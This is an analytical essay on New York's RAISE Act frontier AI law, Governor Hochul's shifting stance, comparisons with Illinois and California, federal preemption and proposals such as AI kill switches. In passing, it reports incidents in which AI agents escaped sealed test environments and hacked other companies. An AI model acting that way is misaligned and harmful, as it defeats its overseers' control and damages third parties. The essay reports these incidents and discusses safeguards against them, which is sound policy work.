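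The Illinois act went beyond both by requiring large developers, from 1 January 2028, to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, no other state requires this. New York's sponsors had dropped a similar requirement before the legislature voted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also included whistleblower obligations, which California has and New York left out.

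Illinois took at least its incident-reporting deadlines from New York. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers there have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents and 24 hours in emergencies, the same as in New York. If Hochul's 15-day proposal had survived, Illinois would have had two states with a 15-day deadline to copy and none with a shorter one, so the sponsors' late bargaining probably affected Illinois's law as well as New York's.

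So SB 53 did not become a maximum, at least not for long. Even OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audits. Calvin told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised, because he would have expected the company to push for a law without them. On 15 July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) included independent audits among the core elements that states should share.

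The critics can still find support in that statement. Lehane credited California with creating the disclosure framework and Illinois with adding verification, but credited New York only with showing that other states could adopt the approach. He also warned against "policy creep," meaning states adding provisions beyond the shared core. Illinois raised the standard with the consent of a leading company. No state has yet passed a stricter frontier law over the industry's united opposition, as the RAISE Act's sponsors originally tried to do. An annual compliance audit is also milder than the deployment ban that New York gave up.

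Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to one standard. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national rule, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are fair. The core duties match, so a developer can reuse much of its compliance work across all three states, but it will need an auditor for Illinois and a disclosure statement for New York.

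### Bores's defeat

Bores lost the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, finishing second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had spent more than $7.6 million to defeat him.

Bores's loss is weak evidence that the super PAC's campaign worked. Other groups spent heavily on his side, though estimates vary. The New York Times counted $6.5 million from four super PACs that supported him or attacked his rivals. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (2026) put spending by one group alone, Public First Action, at $10 million. Anthropic is among that group's funders, so AI money was spent both for and against Bores. He also faced well-known rivals, including Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and the lawyer George Conway. Bores might have lost without any ads about AI, and the attacks may also have won him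 attention and donations that a state legislator would not normally get.

Bores believed the larger purpose was to frighten other politicians away from regulating AI. If so, it did not stop Illinois, where Pritzker signed a law stricter than New York's within weeks of the primary. But OpenAI had endorsed the bill, so his decision is weak evidence of how a governor would act on one that the whole industry opposed.

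## What has Hochul said about AI risk, and what has she done since signing?

Hochul first treated AI as an opportunity for research and business. In her January 2024 State of the State address, the governor's annual agenda speech, she proposed Empire AI, a group of research institutions that would share a large computing center. Route Fifty's *New York governor pledges to ‘shape the trajectory’ of AI development* (2024) reported a $400 million investment and quoted her aim of making New York a "national leader in AI research and innovation." That October her office announced that research would begin within months, in a release that the State University of New York republished as *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (2024).

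When Hochul promoted the project, she discussed safety in terms of who had access to powerful computers. In Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence*, she says that large technology companies control a growing share of the available computing power and that researchers and small companies are falling behind, with "enormous implications for AI safety and society at large." She wanted to give more people access to these machines, whereas the RAISE Act's sponsors were worried about what the companies that already had them might build.

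In June 2025, the same week the legislature passed the RAISE Act, Hochul wrote to US Senate leaders to oppose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House had put into President Trump's tax bill. She wrote that the ban "undermines the states' fundamental right and responsibility" to protect their citizens (quoted in Campbell 2025). The Senate later removed the ban. Her letter did not commit her to supporting the RAISE Act, since a governor can want the power to regulate AI and still prefer a light law.

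She made the same complaint about Washington in December. While the redline was under discussion, her spokesperson told Axios that New York was acting "in the absence of federal leadership on responsible AI." GovTech's *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards* reproduces Hochul's signing statement, in which she presented the law as a "unified benchmark" with California's and accused the federal government of failing to protect the public.

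### The dispute with Washington

Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with it, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) overstates the order's effect by describing it as a ban on states enforcing their AI laws. Congress can override a state law and a court can strike one down, so the order's main threat to New York is a lawsuit.

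The New York Law Journal interpreted the signing as defiance of Trump. The dates support that reading only modestly. Hochul had received the bill and returned her redline two days before Trump's order, so the order doesn't explain the timing of her decision or why she wanted a weaker bill. But she could easily have used the order as an excuse to veto the bill, and she didn't.

Hochul used harsher language at a press conference in Manhattan on 21 September 2026, calling Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions." Spangler notes that Trump had dismissed worst-case AI scenarios as a "hoax" and warned that too much regulation would help China. A White House official replied to Hochul by email that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation and that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy."

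The RAISE Act is a poor example of a conflicting state law, because Hochul had it rewritten to match California's. The official's other point is harder to answer. A company that offers one model nationwide will often follow the strictest large state's law everywhere, so a few governors can in effect set rules for people who never voted for them. If Hochul now goes further than California, the complaint about conflicting laws will be stronger.

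As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not overridden the Act. StateScoop reported on 18 November that the Great American AI Act, a proposal that would preempt state AI laws, was still a discussion draft. Its backers planned to gather comments before introducing it and splitting it among committees. A coalition of state lawmakers had urged Congress in June to reject it. Neither Spangler's account of the dispute in September nor StateScoop's in November mentions a federal lawsuit against New York over the RAISE Act. The task force may see little reason to hurry, since no one has to comply with the amended law until January.

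### A new office and talk of a kill switch

Hochul started building on the RAISE Act before the legislature had passed the act's amendments. In her State of the State address on 13 January 2026, she proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, within the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS). The December deal had called for an office to oversee frontier developers. DIGIT would have a wider role, enforcing a suite of AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) noted that her agenda also included labels recording the origin of AI-generated content and a register of data brokers. Tech:NYC, which had wanted the RAISE Act to follow California's law, welcomed DIGIT as "a forward-thinking move."

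In July she signed an executive order halting construction of large data centers for a year, Spangler reports.

The September press conference followed several incidents in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Hochul appeared with Bores, Gounardes and Attorney General Letitia James to announce DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and previously ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California. Hochul said developers would have to start registering in November and enforcement would begin in January.

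Gilman arrived nine months after Hochul signed the Act and a little over three months before it takes effect. His office, which had no full-time staff until late September, must handle companies' incident reports and quarterly risk assessments, report every year on the safety of frontier models, and recommend changes to the Act.

Hochul also raised the possibility of "AI kill switches," which would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency (Edwards, 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*). Newsom's recent proposals in California had already included one. In Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran had already proposed that developers keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" certain systems.

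Hochul was much less definite. The summary above Spangler's article reports her saying that the state could require such a safeguard, but the article itself says only that the state could investigate it. Clark (2026), in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*, similarly reports that the state could "consider" kill switches next. The law that takes effect on 1 January requires registration, published safety frameworks and incident reports, but the kill switch is only an idea. Clark separately lists the TERMINATOR Act, a new bill that would expand the RAISE Act. This bill is not a proposal by the governor.

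DIGIT probably could not impose a kill switch by itself, because its power to add requirements mainly concerns reporting. Requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism goes well beyond that, so Hochul would most likely need a new statute. DIGIT might more easily make developers disclose whether they can shut a model down, and how quickly.

A statute would have to specify who may use the switch. If only the company can, the law would mostly formalize what developers can already do with models running on their own servers. If state officials can order a shutdown, they would need a legal test for when to do it, and New York would again have to debate how much risk is unreasonable. Neither version would shut down copies of a model whose weights other people had downloaded or stolen.

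### Preparing for January

On 29 September, Hochul held a meeting on AI's impact on the state (CBS News, *New York's top leaders brainstorm AI policy recommendations*, 2026). Practical steps followed in November.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027.

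Another proposal would use DIGIT's position inside a financial regulator. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. That could help states without a comparable office.

On the day the portal opened, Hochul also presented the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at SUNY's Binghamton University. Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) reports that the center will employ about 80 scientists and should open by the new year. Greg Morrisett, its interim co-director, said the scientists would look for ways to stop AI agents from escaping test environments and better ways to evaluate companies' safeguards. They will use Empire AI's computers. "Nobody can top this," Hochul said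 of the computing power, excluding the private sector.

Hochul had announced the center in January, before that summer's incidents, with a $30 million donation from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and others (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). SUNY described it then as a home for basic technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI. The November announcement put more emphasis on testing the companies' systems.

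SUNY and the state are adding $25 million, for a total of $55 million, more than half of it private. That is a little under $700,000 per scientist, probably enough for a few years of work but not for a permanent institution. Secunda also chairs Empire AI's board, but he does not run a frontier AI company that the center would have to evaluate.

Shanklin (2026), in *New York will independently test AI models*, writes that the center will check companies' work instead of taking their word for it. How much it can check depends on its access to their models, and the RAISE Act gives it little help because it doesn't require outside audits. Spangler's report on the announcement doesn't name any developer that has agreed to supply models.

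Without such agreements, the scientists could still test any model that the public can use, and could examine models with downloadable weights more closely. They could not test a model before its release, or one that a company uses only internally. The lack of access to internal models is a serious gap, because the Act's quarterly assessments are about those models and the state would have only the developer's own account of them.

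The center's researchers will also assess the safety frameworks that companies produce under the Act. Hell Gate says companies must submit these frameworks to the state, though the Act itself requires only publication. The researchers can read the public versions in either case, and 80 specialists would give DIGIT expertise it could hardly hire on its own. People who test models professionally might be more likely than a small office of compliance lawyers to notice when a framework is too vague.

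James announced the third piece on 17 November, an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) unit in her office. Voters elect New York's attorney general separately from the governor, so this was her decision, not Hochul's. Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT will collect the reports and write the rules, and ASSET will take companies to court. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the unit, according to StateScoop. Her staff will also work on privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety, so they will have to divide their time between frontier AI and more familiar cases.

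In September, James's office had also publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. The RAISE Act itself, however, still does not ban retaliation against workers who use it.

ASSET will also enforce some of the state's consumer laws on AI. One restricts chatbot features that could harm children, as Hochul proposed in January, and takes effect in June 2027, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

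Hochul acted on two more AI bills in the last week of November. On 23 November she vetoed a bill requiring warnings about AI's accuracy, saying it might violate federal free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The next day she signed a ban on selling toys with built-in AI chatbots. The ban starts after 90 days and lasts five years (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). At the toy signing she promised a package of AI proposals for her January 2027 address (Clark, 2026, *Hochul eyes AI in her 2027 policy agenda*).

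### Was September an about-face?

Edwards, writing for Hell Gate, called the September announcement "a significant about-face." Hochul had weakened the RAISE Act the year before and was now looking for ways to strengthen it.

The comparison has some merit because in 2025 Hochul removed the release ban, the general duty to install safeguards and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction. A kill switch under state control would serve much the same purpose as an injunction against a dangerous model, but faster. Even a switch that only the company could use would be a required safeguard, the kind of duty she removed.

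But a kill switch would not bring back the release ban. It works after a model is in use, so a company could still release a very dangerous model as long as it could turn the model off. A kill switch also partly avoids Hochul's objection in her approval memorandum that the legislature's duties were too vague. An engineer can check whether a shutdown mechanism works, but there is no comparable test for whether a risk is unreasonable. She could therefore support a kill switch without conceding that she had been wrong about the ban.

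Most of her September announcements were also not new policy. Hiring Gilman and opening registration carried out the law she had negotiated. She had proposed DIGIT and announced the Binghamton center in January, well before the summer's incidents. Only the kill switch suggested policy beyond the December 2025 deal.

Hochul was arguably consistent while California and the AI industry changed around her. In 2025 she took California's law as her model. In September 2026 she took up an idea that Newsom had already raised. That same month, StateScoop reports, he ordered California officials to speed up a system of independent safety audits. If her rule is to stay close to California, she followed it both times. Spangler notes that executives of several major AI companies also called for an industrywide slowdown that September, which made a safety proposal look less like an attack on the state's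 economy.

Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) gives a less flattering version of the same reading, describing her tech decisions as part of a long practice of balancing industry against progressive groups such as labor unions. Her veto and her signature on successive days in November 2026 fit that description, though she gave a legal reason for the veto.

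Electoral politics may have played a part too. The press conference came six weeks before Hochul faced re-election, and polling had shown large majorities in favor of the original RAISE Act, so talking about a kill switch carried little political risk. But she kept acting on AI after the vote, with the center, the toy ban and the promise of a 2027 package, so the campaign cannot be the whole explanation.

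The change in Hochul's public statements can fairly be called an about-face, but her actions have not changed as much. She went from talking about the benefits of matching California to calling for more safeguards, yet as of early December 2026 she had not restored any of the limits on models that she removed. The January package could change that. Gounardes's pending bill to set minimum standards for safety frameworks would let the state judge again whether a company's precautions are good enough. Supporting that bill, or a kill switch that state officials could use, would be a real reversal for Hochul, unlike adding more disclosure rules or banning more products like chatbot toys.
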